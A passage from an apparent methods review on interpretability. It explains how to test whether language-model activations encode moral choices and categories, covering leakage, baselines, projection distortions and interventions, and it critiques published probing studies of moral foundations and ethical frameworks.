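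Near-copies can also push accuracy below chance. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of almost identical texts, one of which contradicted something the model had memorised. With a random split, accuracy at one layer was 24%, because many test texts had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training set. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56%. Translations of a dilemma usually share a label, so dividing them between the training and test sets would more likely inflate accuracy.

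Keeping all variants of the same problem on the same side of the split doesn't always change the results, but researchers have to run the test both ways to find out. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports almost perfect detection of corrupted reasoning in five models. Keeping the variants together changed the scores by at most 0.003, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A stricter test holds out a whole type of dilemma, such as all the dilemmas about age. If the probe still works on the held-out type, it has found something that the types share. If it fails, the activations may still encode the choice, but in a different way for each type. Sparing the young and sparing the larger group are both orange in our plot, but the model may not represent them along the same direction.

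### Word counts and shuffled labels

A probe might succeed only because some words tend to accompany a choice. To check this, we can train the same kind of classifier on the prompt's text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the standard method, TF-IDF, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is how often the word occurs in the prompt, adjusted to give rare words more weight. The researchers tried four text-only classifiers, based on words, word pairs, short character sequences and prompt length, and compared their probes with the best of the four.

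The difference this makes can be large. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), probes had to identify which of ten emotions a text described:

| Method | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe on the initial token vectors | 54.5% |
| Best probe, layer 11 | 63.6% |

The best probe is 54 points better than guessing but only 9 points better than word counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats only the margin over the strongest baseline as evidence of information internal to the model. This is a sensible rule for claims about processing beyond the words. But a probe that only matches the baseline doesn't show that the model lacks a representation, since the model may represent information that the words also reveal.

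Plain word counts are too weak a baseline for some trolley dilemmas. If we swap the two groups, the counts stay the same, so they can't help predict whether the model picks the first group or the second. A better baseline counts the characters on each side separately. With the 18 character types in MultiTP, this gives 36 numbers per dilemma. A classifier trained on them could learn, for example, that the model usually spares the side with more children.

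Shuffling the labels can help find mistakes in the analysis. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises rerunning everything with the shuffled labels, including preprocessing and any selection steps. Accuracy should then fall to about 50%. If it stays clearly higher, information about the test set has probably leaked into the training. For translated dilemmas, it's best to swap labels between whole scenarios, so that the English and Chinese versions still agree as often as before.

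Neither control covers a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another. Yen tested whether the probe for contradictions also worked on a new task, in which a model split biographies into separate claims. Each biography contained a wrong year, and the model sometimes replaced it with the right one. At the last layer, the probe ranked a corrected claim above a copied one 98% of the time. But the middle 95% of randomly chosen directions scored between 9% and 91%. A score of 85% on a transfer from English to Chinese might therefore mean little, unless most random directions do much worse on the same prompts.

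After Yen corrected for testing 21 layers, the original probe still beat random directions only at the last layer, and only with two of the three ways of drawing those directions. Probes trained directly on the claims scored at least 96% at every layer, so the information was easy to find, but there was little evidence that the original probe detected the same thing in both tasks.

### Accuracy, uncertainty and the choice of layer

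Ordinary accuracy is misleading when one choice dominates. If a model spares the humans in 95% of dilemmas about species, a classifier that always predicts that choice is right 95% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the probe's accuracy on the orange points and its accuracy on the blue points. The classifier above gets 100% on one color and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

The uncertainty should reflect the number of scenarios. If our 400 prompts were independent, an accuracy of 77% would have a 95% interval of about ±4 percentage points. If the probe always gets both translations of a dilemma right or both wrong, there are only 200 independent cases, and the interval is about ±6 points. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this dependence. It draws 200 scenarios at random with replacement, includes all versions of each, recalculates the accuracy, and repeats this a few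 thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. This interval leaves out the variation from retraining the probe on different data.

Picking the best of many layers also inflates the score. With 40 dilemmas and no real signal, the best of 32 independent layers would reach about 66% by chance. With 400 it would be about 55%. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a test that allows for this. Its statistic $T$ is the largest difference, over all layers, between the probe's balanced accuracy and that of a baseline. The test shuffles the labels $B$ times, recalculates every layer each time and keeps the largest difference. The p-value is

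$$\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with a difference of at least }T}{1+B}$$

If none of 999 shuffles does as well as the real labels, the p-value is 0.001. The test accounts for the search over layers because the same search is repeated for each shuffle.

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) took many of these precautions with stories about blame in English and Chinese. They tested whether activations from five models encoded facts about a character, such as whether the character acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. They trained separate probes for each language, so a story's translation could not leak into the training set. For stories built from templates, they held out all the stories from one of eight settings at a time, such as those about companies.

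Probes for intention and obligation approached 90% balanced accuracy in the three larger models. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%. In those three models, the probes trained on the correct labels also beat a text baseline that used counts of short character sequences at most layers. However, the activations were recorded after the model had written out its reasoning, while the text baseline used only the story. If the model wrote that a character acted deliberately, a probe may only be detecting those words. Adding the written reasoning to the baseline would make the comparison fairer.

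### Silhouette scores and separability

A silhouette score compares distances, so it can be close to zero for classes that a probe separates almost perfectly. In the synthetic data, two points in the same language are on average 90.5 apart, and two points in different languages are 92.7 apart. The silhouette score for language is therefore

$$\frac{92.7-90.5}{92.7}\approx 0.02$$

Yet the averages of the two languages are 20 standard deviations apart along the language direction, and a probe trained on the 400 points would almost never confuse the languages. The probe uses only one direction, whereas each distance in the silhouette score also includes noise from the other 4,095. For the choice, the silhouette score is below 0.001, but the difference-of-means probe still reaches 79% accuracy.

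If we calculate the silhouette score from the dots in the PCA plot instead, the score for language rises to nearly 0.8, because the projection removes most of the noise. A published silhouette score is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which space they calculated it in.

Language is also easy to decode from real models' activations. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), linear probes identified which of five languages a text was in with more than 90% accuracy in six models, at every layer after the initial token vectors. We can't infer from this accuracy alone whether the languages are far apart or whether language affects the activations more than the choice does. To support a claim about distance, we need to measure distances, for example by comparing the average distance between a dilemma and its translation with the average distance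 between two dilemmas in the same language.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares probes with clustering in networks that classify images. Only a probe can divide evenly spread points, like the earlier grid of orange and blue dots, but clustering can reveal changes between layers after the probe's accuracy has reached its maximum.

### Comparing probes with t-SNE plots

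Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, compared probes with t-SNE plots on the older language models BERT and GPT-2. Their probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, which can learn curved boundaries as well as flat ones. In some cases a probe classified BERT activations accurately even though a t-SNE plot of the same activations showed no clusters for the two classes.

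The probes for complex sentences also clearly outperformed word counts. Complex English sentences averaged 25 words and simple ones 14, so the probes may have relied on length. Even if they did, the activations contained information that distinguished complex from simple sentences, and t-SNE didn't show it.

The researchers then produced clusters in a t-SNE plot by selectively removing data. They used 922 image captions, half of them with ambiguous verbs. A probe distinguished ambiguous captions from the others with 58% accuracy, compared with 66% using word counts, so they had no evidence that the model represented ambiguity beyond differences in vocabulary. The t-SNE plot showed no clusters either. They next found the two captions from opposite classes whose activations were furthest apart. From each class, they kept the points closest to that class's extreme caption and the points furthest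 from the other class's, and dropped about half of the data. The new t-SNE plot showed visible clusters for the two classes.

Both accuracy figures are for the full set of captions. A probe trained and tested on the selected half might do much better, because splitting the data can't correct for a selection that already used the labels. Suppose 400 points are evenly spaced along a line and coloured by coin flip, with the extreme orange point at the right end and the extreme blue one at the left. On a line, the points closest to one end are also the furthest from the other, so the procedure keeps the right-hand quarter of the orange points and the left-hand quarter of the blue ones. A probe would classify held-out points from these two distant clusters perfectly, but it would be right only half the time on newly generated points.

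#### Can clear clusters go with low accuracy?

Bhattacharya and colleagues think a plot cannot show clear clusters when a properly trained classifier has low accuracy. They mean clusters that match the classes, since one of their own plots has two clusters that do not.

This is true for accuracy on the training points but uninformative, because a hyperplane could almost certainly separate all 922 captions in the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations even if the labels were random. For held-out accuracy, there are at least two kinds of exception.

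Suppose we have only eight dilemmas, each in 50 paraphrases, and the model always makes the same choice for all paraphrases of a dilemma. A t-SNE plot colored by choice could show eight clusters, each in a single color. If the choices follow no pattern that carries over from one dilemma to the next, a probe tested on new dilemmas will do no better than guessing. The same probe would look perfect if we split the paraphrases randomly into training and test sets.

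The other exception applies only to linear probes. Suppose, as in the earlier example of opposite choice directions, that orange is above blue in English and below it in Chinese, but the gaps are wide enough for t-SNE to show four separate clusters. Each cluster has a single colour, but a linear probe trained on both languages would have a held-out accuracy close to 50%, because the orange and blue averages are the same. A small neural network like the ones Bhattacharya and colleagues used could learn the pattern.

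The claim is still roughly right in ordinary cases. t-SNE doesn't use the labels, so it is very unlikely to separate hundreds of independent prompts by label if the activations contain no information about the labels. But "impossible" is too strong. The exceptions include prompts that are paraphrases or translations of one another, which are common in studies of moral dilemmas.

#### Newer comparisons

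Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch in OLMo-2 models. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, they recorded activations at the end of instructions for eight tasks, such as giving the antonym of an adjective, and plotted them with LDA, which uses the task labels. Straight lines could not separate the task clusters in two dimensions, but hyperplanes in the full activation space could. With eight classes, LDA can produce up to seven useful axes, so a two-dimensional plot may leave out five of them. The separation in the full space may partly reflect vocabulary, since many rephrasings of an instruction probably share key words.

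Even when a plot shows clear clusters and a probe separates them perfectly, both may reflect something other than the distinction being tested. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B deductive, inductive and abductive (finding the best explanation) reasoning problems, 250 of each. A UMAP plot showed three separate clusters, and a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each kind of problem came from a different benchmark, so the probe could equally well have learned to recognise the benchmarks by their topics and format.

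When the researchers removed everything in the activations that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Their conclusion that the separation came entirely from format goes too far. Each benchmark contains only one kind of reasoning, so removing what the benchmark predicts also removes any difference between the kinds of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented them differently. A test that could settle the question would need benchmarks that each contain more than one kind of reasoning.

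Researchers still use t-SNE to support a probe's result. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) presents a two-cluster t-SNE plot as confirmation that the probe found a "genuine geometric separation". The probe's score of more than 0.9 is much better evidence than the plot. Bergam and colleagues proved that activations with almost no gap between the clusters could produce the same plot, so it can't confirm how far apart the classes are.

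### Checking the projection

Other checks compare a plot with the activations without using labels. They can show how much the plot distorts the data, but not whether the activations encode the choice.

**Neighbour preservation** is the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the full space that are still among its ten nearest in the plot. It would be about 2.5% for 400 points placed at random, and below 10% in the PCA plot of the synthetic data. Nearly all of a dot's neighbours in that plot share its language, but which points of that language appear near it is mostly arbitrary. Two related measures distinguish the possible errors. Trustworthiness falls when points that are far apart in the full space become neighbours in the plot, and continuity falls when neighbours in the full space end up far apart in the plot.

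**A distance-against-distance plot**, also called a Shepard diagram, has one dot for each pair of activations. The dot's horizontal position is the distance between the two activations in the full space, and its vertical position is the distance between them in the projection. If the projection preserved relative distances, the dots would lie on a straight line through the origin. The 400 synthetic points give 79,800 pairs. Pairs within a language are about 90.5 apart in the full space and 5 apart in the PCA plot, while pairs from different languages are about 92.7 apart in the full space and 22 apart in the plot. The diagram would show that PCA has turned a 2.4% difference in distance into a more than fourfold one.

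Stress summarises the same comparison in one number:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\hat d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance in the full space and $\hat d_{ij}$ is the distance in the plot. Stress is 0 when the projection preserves every distance, and about 0.86 for the synthetic PCA plot. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* points out that a stress value, such as 0.2, is hard to interpret for a single plot. The diagram is more useful because it shows which distances changed. For t-SNE, stress also depends on the arbitrary scale of the plot, so we would need to rescale the plot first.

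Running t-SNE with several random seeds shows whether the layout depends on its random start. A new run may rotate or mirror the whole plot, so it's better to compare each point's neighbours between runs than its position. We can also leave out a random 10% of the scenarios in each run to test whether the layout depends on a few of them.

| Check | Problem it can detect | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
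| Neighbour preservation | False or missing neighbours | Exaggerated gaps between groups |
| Distance-against-distance plot | Stretched or compressed distances | A choice signal too weak to affect distances |
| Repeated seeds | Layouts that depend on chance | Distortions that occur in every run |

Neighbour preservation and similar scores also depend on how many neighbours we count. A t-SNE plot may preserve each point's nearest 10 neighbours well and its nearest 100 badly, so it's worth reporting scores for more than one neighbour count.

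### Encoded and used

Even a probe that passes all these tests doesn't show that the model uses the information, so researchers also need to intervene on the activations.

Yu and colleagues pushed activations along the directions their probes had found. They compared the effect with that of equally large pushes in random directions and in directions from probes trained on shuffled labels. For intention and obligation, pushes at 60% and 80% of the model's depth changed judgments of responsibility and blame as expected in all five models. Probes could often decode controllability, which is whether the character could have prevented the harm, but pushing along those directions had the expected effect only at isolated layers.

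*Decoded but Unused* (2026) reports a much sharper contrast for moral framing. The researchers wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of 100 dilemmas from *Game of Thrones* and *Attack on Titan*. They tested the small model Gemma 3 4B before and after it was trained to follow instructions, keeping all versions of a dilemma on the same side of the train-test split. Linear probes distinguished sympathetic from condemning versions with 92% accuracy in the original model and 97% in the trained one.

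The researchers measured the verdict by subtracting the model's raw score for "No" from its raw score for "Yes". In the trained model, this difference was on average 12.18 higher for sympathetic versions than for condemning ones. In the original model, it was 0.04 higher, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Interventions confirmed that the trained model used the framing. At layer 20, the researchers replaced the last-token activation for a sympathetic version of a dilemma with the one for the condemning version. In the 83 dilemmas where framing had a large enough effect to measure this reliably, the replacement reproduced about 89% of the effect of changing the text. The opposite replacement reproduced 52%. At layer 25, removing a four-dimensional subspace chosen to capture the difference in framing eliminated 99% of the framing's effect on the verdict, compared with at most 5% for random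 four-dimensional subspaces.

The evidence that the original model ignored the framing is weaker. Without instruction training, the model may not have been likely to answer "Yes" or "No" at all, in which case the difference between those scores is little evidence of its judgment. But the result shows that a probe can be almost equally accurate in two models whose measured verdicts respond very differently to the framing. The PCA plots didn't reveal this difference either, because the sympathetic and condemning dots formed separate clouds in both models.

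## What published plots of moral representations support

An early PCA plot of morality appears in a 2022 paper by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues. They computed sentence embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole sentence, for short questions about clearly good and clearly bad actions. The first principal component ran roughly from bad to good and agreed fairly well with people's ratings, so the researchers called it the moral direction.

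The agreement with the ratings is better evidence than the plot. But choosing actions that range from good to bad makes a moral first component more likely, because the actions then vary a lot morally. In a set of trolley dilemmas, where someone dies either way, the same direction might explain very little of the variance. The method also can't show whether a model has one moral direction or several, because the first component is a single direction by definition.

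Katharina Hämmerl and colleagues later applied the method to multilingual models in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. The moral scores differed between languages, but the differences didn't necessarily match those in human opinion.

### Colours sorted by construction

Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, drew a map of fairness. The sentences described fair acts in one half of the cases and unfair acts in the other. An embedding model based on GPT-3.5 turned each sentence into 1,536 numbers. Fitz then defined a fairness direction with five pairs of opposite phrases, such as "it was beneficial" and "it was harmful", by adding up the differences between their vectors. The map took five more steps:

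1. Calculate each sentence's score along the fairness direction.
2. Divide the range of scores into overlapping slices.
3. Cluster the sentences in each slice by their full vectors, and draw each cluster as a node.
4. Connect two nodes if they share a sentence.
5. Colour each node by its fairness score.

The finished map is dark at the unfair end and bright at the fair end. Fitz concludes that the space of sentences divides into a fair and an unfair region, and that the model has therefore learned a moral dimension.

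The sorting of the colours is circular, because the scores that colour the nodes also define the slices. Suppose the scores run from −5 to 5, each slice is 2 units wide, and a new slice starts every unit. Connected nodes come from overlapping slices, so their average scores differ by less than 3. The colours must therefore change gradually along the connections, even if the scores came from a random direction or measured sentence length. A map of an untrained model would also have sorted colours, although Fitz argues that the separation could hardly occur in such a model.

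The construction doesn't force the map to break into two pieces, so a break would be somewhat more informative. It would mean that no sentence has a score in the overlap between two slices. But Fitz chose sentences that people consider fair or unfair, so intermediate scores may be rare for that reason alone. It's also unclear whether the map does break, because the paper's text describes the two regions as disconnected, while a caption describes a link through one cluster of morally ambiguous sentences.

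Fitz also coloured the map by human judgement, which avoids the circularity because the human labels were not used to produce the layout. If the colours are still well sorted, the fairness score matches human judgement. The share of sentences that the score classifies correctly would measure this match more directly, and we could compare it with the share classified correctly by counting words. The comparison matters because one of the ten phrases used to find the direction mentions prison and punishment, which are likely topics in sentences about unfair acts.

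A plot by Shi has a related problem. Each of its 720 dots shows Qwen2.5-7B's last-token activation at layer 10 for one moral question. The first axis is a probe's direction for the question's framing, which cites either a rule or the consequences. The second is a probe's direction for the benchmark's verdict, permissible or not. Positions on the first axis correlate with the framing at 0.90, and positions on the second correlate with the verdict at 0.86. Neither axis correlates much with the other label.

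Shi trained the probes on the same 720 questions, so some of this separation comes from fitting the axes. With 720 points of noise in 3,584 dimensions, an axis fitted to random labels would put the two groups √(3,584/720) = 2.2 standard deviations on either side of zero, which gives a correlation of 0.91. A second, independent set of random labels would give another axis unrelated to the first. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so chance probably contributed less to Shi's plot, but the plot alone doesn't show how much.

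Shi's tests on other questions are more informative:

| Questions used for testing | Accuracy of the framing probe |
|---|---|
| Held-out questions with the same templates | 100% |
| Three sources, each left out of training in turn | 90% to 100% |
| A fourth source, also left out of training | 51.7% |
| 32 newly written questions | 59.4% |

The probe failed on the fourth source, where both framings begin with the same words, which suggests that it relied on the templates. It got 19 of the 32 new questions right, and guessing would get at least 19 right about one time in five. A detector that only looked for words from a hand-picked list got 75% right.

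When Shi pushed activations along the framing direction, the model's preference between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" moved by 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions. The framing direction does seem to affect verdicts, even if it represents the wording of a question more than a style of moral reasoning.

### Clusters that follow wording or topic

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, used a benchmark with separate sets of scenarios for five ethical frameworks: deontology (duties), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and common sense. They used UMAP to plot last-token activations from layer 20 of Mistral-7B-Instruct and coloured the points by framework. The virtue prompts are mostly separate from the rest, while some of the other frameworks partly overlap.

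The researchers describe the plot as an illustration and base their claims on probes. This is sensible because each framework has its own question template. Virtue prompts describe a behaviour and a trait and ask whether one reflects the other, while justice prompts ask whether a scenario is just. On its own, the plot shows only that differently worded tasks produce different activations.

For each framework, Xu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the benchmark's answers, then tested it on the other four. In Llama-3.3-70B, at about two-thirds of the model's depth, a probe trained on deontology predicted the correct answer for about 67% of virtue prompts, while one trained on common sense did so for only about 51% of justice prompts. The researchers argue that a single good-bad direction would transfer equally well to every framework, so the model must represent the frameworks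 separately.

That argument depends on a false assumption, that the labels mean the same thing in every set. The correct answer to a virtue prompt is "yes" if the behaviour is cruel and the trait is "cruel". In the utilitarian set, the label depends on whether the more pleasant scenario is option A or B, and the order is randomised. A probe that had found a perfect good-bad direction could fail on both sets. The failure to transfer between common sense and justice is better evidence, since the labels in both sets depend on some kind of approval.

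Even there, the templates may shift the activations as languages do, which can bring a probe's accuracy close to 50% even if the good-bad direction is identical in both sets. The probes remained highly confident when they failed, as such a shift would predict. Subtracting each framework's average activation before the test would show how much of the failure the shift explains.

Xu and colleagues later ran two checks that weakened their own interpretation. They rephrased the test scenarios without changing the meaning, and the probes' predictions for the two versions were only weakly correlated. They also pushed activations along the probe directions, which changed whether the model preferred option A or B but didn't make its ethical answers more accurate. They conclude that the probes partly detect the wording of the benchmark.

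Topics can also produce clusters. For *Morality is Contextual* (2025), Morlat, Nahon and colleagues created 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six kinds of action, including euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest. They turned the scenarios into vectors with a small embedding model and ran k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters. With six clusters, the result matched the kinds of action almost perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.976 (about 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one).

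When Morlat and colleagues used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, they got 12, and the index fell to 0.786. Most of the extra clusters subdivided a single kind of action. A plot of these vectors would probably show one cluster for euthanasia and another for stealing, regardless of how people or models judged the individual cases.

The researchers also asked 101 people to respond to scenarios with blame, support or neither, then used k-means to cluster the scenarios about each kind of action by the shares of these responses. The three shares add up to 100%, so any two determine the third, and a flat plot can show the data without distortion. K-means still produced clearly different groupings with different random seeds, so projection isn't always the cause of unstable clusters. If scenarios range continuously from mostly blamed to mostly supported, there are no natural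 boundaries between clusters, and the seed may determine where k-means divides them.

Morlat and colleagues prefer their own clustering method, which was more stable than k-means and found four to six groups per action instead of two to four. They point out that k-means grouped scenarios that 40% of people considered immoral with scenarios that 80% considered immoral. A difference that large is probably real. But only about 17 people judged each scenario, so a share near 50% has a margin of error of about ±24 percentage points. Some of the finer groups may therefore be due to chance.

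### Overlapping points and overlapping coordinates

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied 14 personas defined by personality, politics or ethics. The ethical ones included utilitarianism and moral nihilism, the view that nothing is morally right or wrong. For each persona, they used statements written by another language model, 300 that such a person would agree with and 300 that did not fit.

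One study recorded last-token activations at every layer of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then ran PCA separately for each persona. One figure plots the first three components for an anti-immigration persona in Llama 3 8B, with each statement coloured by whether it fits the persona. The colours mix in the first layer and separate clearly in the last.

For the five personality traits, the centres of the two groups were about 0.4 apart at layer 1 and 27 apart at layer 31. Raw distances exaggerate the change, because activation vectors in such models usually get longer from layer to layer. The silhouette score, which corrects for this, rose from 0.50–0.64 to about 0.8.

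Cintas and colleagues calculated these scores after PCA, which kept 66% to 90% of the variance, depending on the persona. If the discarded variance is unrelated to the labels, a score of 0.8 corresponds to roughly 0.5 to 0.7 in the full space. That is still a clear separation, whereas in the synthetic example nearly all of the separation came from discarding noise. But the two groups of statements also differ in vocabulary and tone, so the separation doesn't necessarily represent a persona.

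The researchers also report an overlap between moral nihilism and utilitarianism, which they found with a method called Deep Scan, not from the PCA plots. Deep Scan searches the 4,096 coordinates of an activation for those that best distinguish statements that fit a persona from those that don't. The five ethical personas shared 719 coordinates, or 17.6% of the total. The four political personas shared 9.4%, and the five personality traits shared 7.6%.

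How surprising these shares are depends on how many coordinates the method selects for each persona. If it picked 70% of the coordinates at random for each of five personas, all five would have about 17% of all coordinates in common (0.7⁵).

Groups can also differ from the rest in the same coordinates and still be easy to tell apart. The points (3, 1) and (1, 3) both differ from (0, 0) in the same two coordinates, but a diagonal line separates them. Nihilism and utilitarianism were each relatively easy to distinguish from the other four ethical personas, so it would be a mistake to picture them as two mixed clouds of points. When Cintas and colleagues searched for the statements of one persona among those of all five, 96% of the statements they identified as nihilist were correct, as were 93% of those they identified as utilitarian, although they found only half of the utilitarian statements.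 For the other three personas, between 44% and 63% were correct.

### Directions for moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, developed by psychologists including Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, divides morality into a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson added liberty and trained six probes, one per foundation, to distinguish sentences about that foundation from matched neutral sentences.

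At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine similarity between the six moral probe directions was 0.26. With the same method, the directions for six non-moral distinctions, such as tense, sentiment and topic, averaged 0.013. The moral directions therefore differ but have something in common. The shared part might be emotional charge rather than morality, but the study did not test this.

These similarities were computed in the full space, so no projection has distorted them, but they depend on how the directions are estimated. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the six non-moral concepts with a single pool of neutral sentences instead of matched ones, their average similarity rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral directions. For the moral directions, using the difference between the averages instead of probe weights raised the similarity from 0.22 to 0.41 at the first layer. The first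 component from PCA on the differences between paired sentences explained only 8% to 11% of the variance and poorly predicted which sentences were moral.

The directions also depend heavily on the texts. Reblitz-Richardson estimated them again in OLMo-2 7B from 30 short stories that other researchers had written for the same theory. Each foundation's new direction had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21 with its original one. Different foundations within the original dataset had an average similarity of 0.41 by the same method. So the original care direction may be more similar to the original loyalty direction than to the new care direction. Noise accounts for some of the low similarity between datasets, since there were only five new stories per foundation.

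The foundations would probably not appear as clusters in a plot of the activations. Reblitz-Richardson ran k-means and another clustering algorithm on the 7B model's activations for moral sentences, and the resulting clusters barely matched the foundations. The best agreement at any layer was 0.032, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Because the probes only separated moral sentences from neutral ones, their near-perfect accuracy is not evidence that the foundations can be told apart. The ten-category classifier that Hu and colleagues trained for their English-Chinese comparison is more relevant, since it distinguished moral categories much better than chance.

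Reblitz-Richardson also tested 300 short dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained new probes to distinguish each kind of dilemma from neutral text. On average, 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its two foundation directions, compared with 4% in the planes of unrelated foundations. This is fairly good evidence that the dilemmas share something with their foundations.

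The study concludes that the model represents the moral tension itself rather than a judgement it has already reached. The data don't support this well. The remaining 88% could include narrative style or noise, since each probe learned 2,048 weights from only 16 pairs of texts. The models also made no choices, so there was no judgement to compare with the activations.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, argue more strongly for several separate foundations. They studied 14 models, seven before instruction training and seven after. For each of five foundations, they used about 200 scenarios and calculated the direction from the average activation for the contrasting scenarios to the average for that foundation's scenarios. They then projected Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation onto these directions.

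In all seven models without instruction training, and for every moral foundation, posts about the foundation were further along its direction on average than comparison posts. The gap was between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations at the layer where it was widest. These gaps are modest, although Yu, Yi and colleagues describe the foundations as "highly separable". If the two groups have the same shape and spread, a random post about the foundation scores higher than a random comparison post about 69% of the time with a gap of 0.71, and 55% of the time with a gap of 0.16. In a plot, even the two groups with the widest gap would mostly overlap.

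The interventions provide stronger evidence. The researchers pushed activations along each direction while the models answered a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 model-foundation pairs, the foundation's score changed steadily with the size of the push. So the directions affect the answers, although the gaps between the Reddit posts are small. But a higher score for the target foundation doesn't show that the foundations are separate, because a single shared direction could raise all five scores.

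### One moral axis or several

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (2026) examines six moral systems in 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It reports that each system has its own direction, but that all the directions lie in a shared low-dimensional subspace that represents endorsement. In interventions, one system's direction could replace another's, though how well this worked depended on the target.

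The other studies compared different kinds of text, which could explain much of their disagreement:

| Study | What the direction distinguishes | Reported structure |
|---|---|---|
| Fitz | Good phrases from their opposites | One fairness dimension |
| Reblitz-Richardson | One foundation from neutral text | Separate directions with a shared part |
| Yu, Yi and colleagues | One foundation from contrasting scenarios | Several separate directions |
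| Xu and colleagues | The two answers within one framework | Separate but overlapping frameworks |
| Shi | Rules from consequences, and permissible from not | Two independent directions |

Suppose the average activation for foundation $k$ differs from the neutral average by $m+f_k$, where $m$ is the same for all foundations and $f_k$ is specific to one. To keep the geometry simple, let all these parts be at right angles and all the $f_k$ have the same length. Comparing each foundation with neutral text gives directions with a cosine similarity of

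$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+\|f\|^2}$$

This equals 0.26 if the shared part makes up 26% of the squared length. If we instead compare each of five foundations with the other four, the shared part $m$ cancels out. The direction becomes $f_k$ minus the average of the other four specific parts, and the similarity between any two directions is −0.25, even though the activations are the same. A study that compares foundations with one another therefore can't find a shared part.

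If the directions share a part, it would also be unsurprising for one to partly substitute for another. With a similarity of 0.26, pushing an activation 10 units along the care direction also moves it 2.6 units along the loyalty direction.

Shi's two independent directions are weak evidence of how many moral axes there are, because one represents the way a question is asked and the other could be a single good-bad axis.

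The choice of layer may matter too. Xu and colleagues found that probes transferred best between frameworks at about 65% of a model's depth and less well after that, so the frameworks would look more separate in the last layers. Cintas and colleagues searched for shared coordinates only in the last layer. But in Reblitz-Richardson's 1B model, the average similarity between foundations stayed between 0.22 and 0.27 in all 16 layers, so the choice of layer can't explain much there.

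Instruction training is another possible reason. According to Yu, Yi and colleagues, it widened the gap for care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B but narrowed the gaps for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Reblitz-Richardson studied only models without instruction training, while Shi and Cintas and colleagues studied only models that had it.

Because the studies differ in several of these ways at once, we can't tell which difference matters most. Running both kinds of comparison on the same model, layer and texts would be a simple way to find out. For now, the results fit a shared part plus specific differences better than a single axis or completely separate axes.

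### Moral categories and the model's choices

The colours in all of these plots and maps mark moral categories, personas or human judgements. They do not mark which option the model chose, so the plots and maps cannot show directly whether its activations separate according to that choice.

Xu and colleagues examined models' choices without plotting activations. They selected some scenarios where the probes for deontology and utilitarianism strongly disagreed and others where the probes did not. Each model then answered every scenario ten times at a high temperature. Stronger disagreement between the probes correlated with less consistent answers in Mistral-7B (0.36 across 62 scenarios), Qwen-2.5-7B (0.29) and Llama-3.3-70B (0.32). The researchers did not control for the difficulty of the scenarios, which could cause both the disagreement and the inconsistency.

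Shi's results show how much the choice of colours can matter. A probe on Qwen's activations predicted the benchmark's verdict for every held-out question, but the model's verdict agreed with the benchmark's only 61% of the time. For questions about consequences where the benchmark's verdict was "permissible", they agreed 18% of the time. If we plotted those questions and coloured the dots by the model's verdict instead of the benchmark's, about four in five would change colour, but their positions would stay the same.
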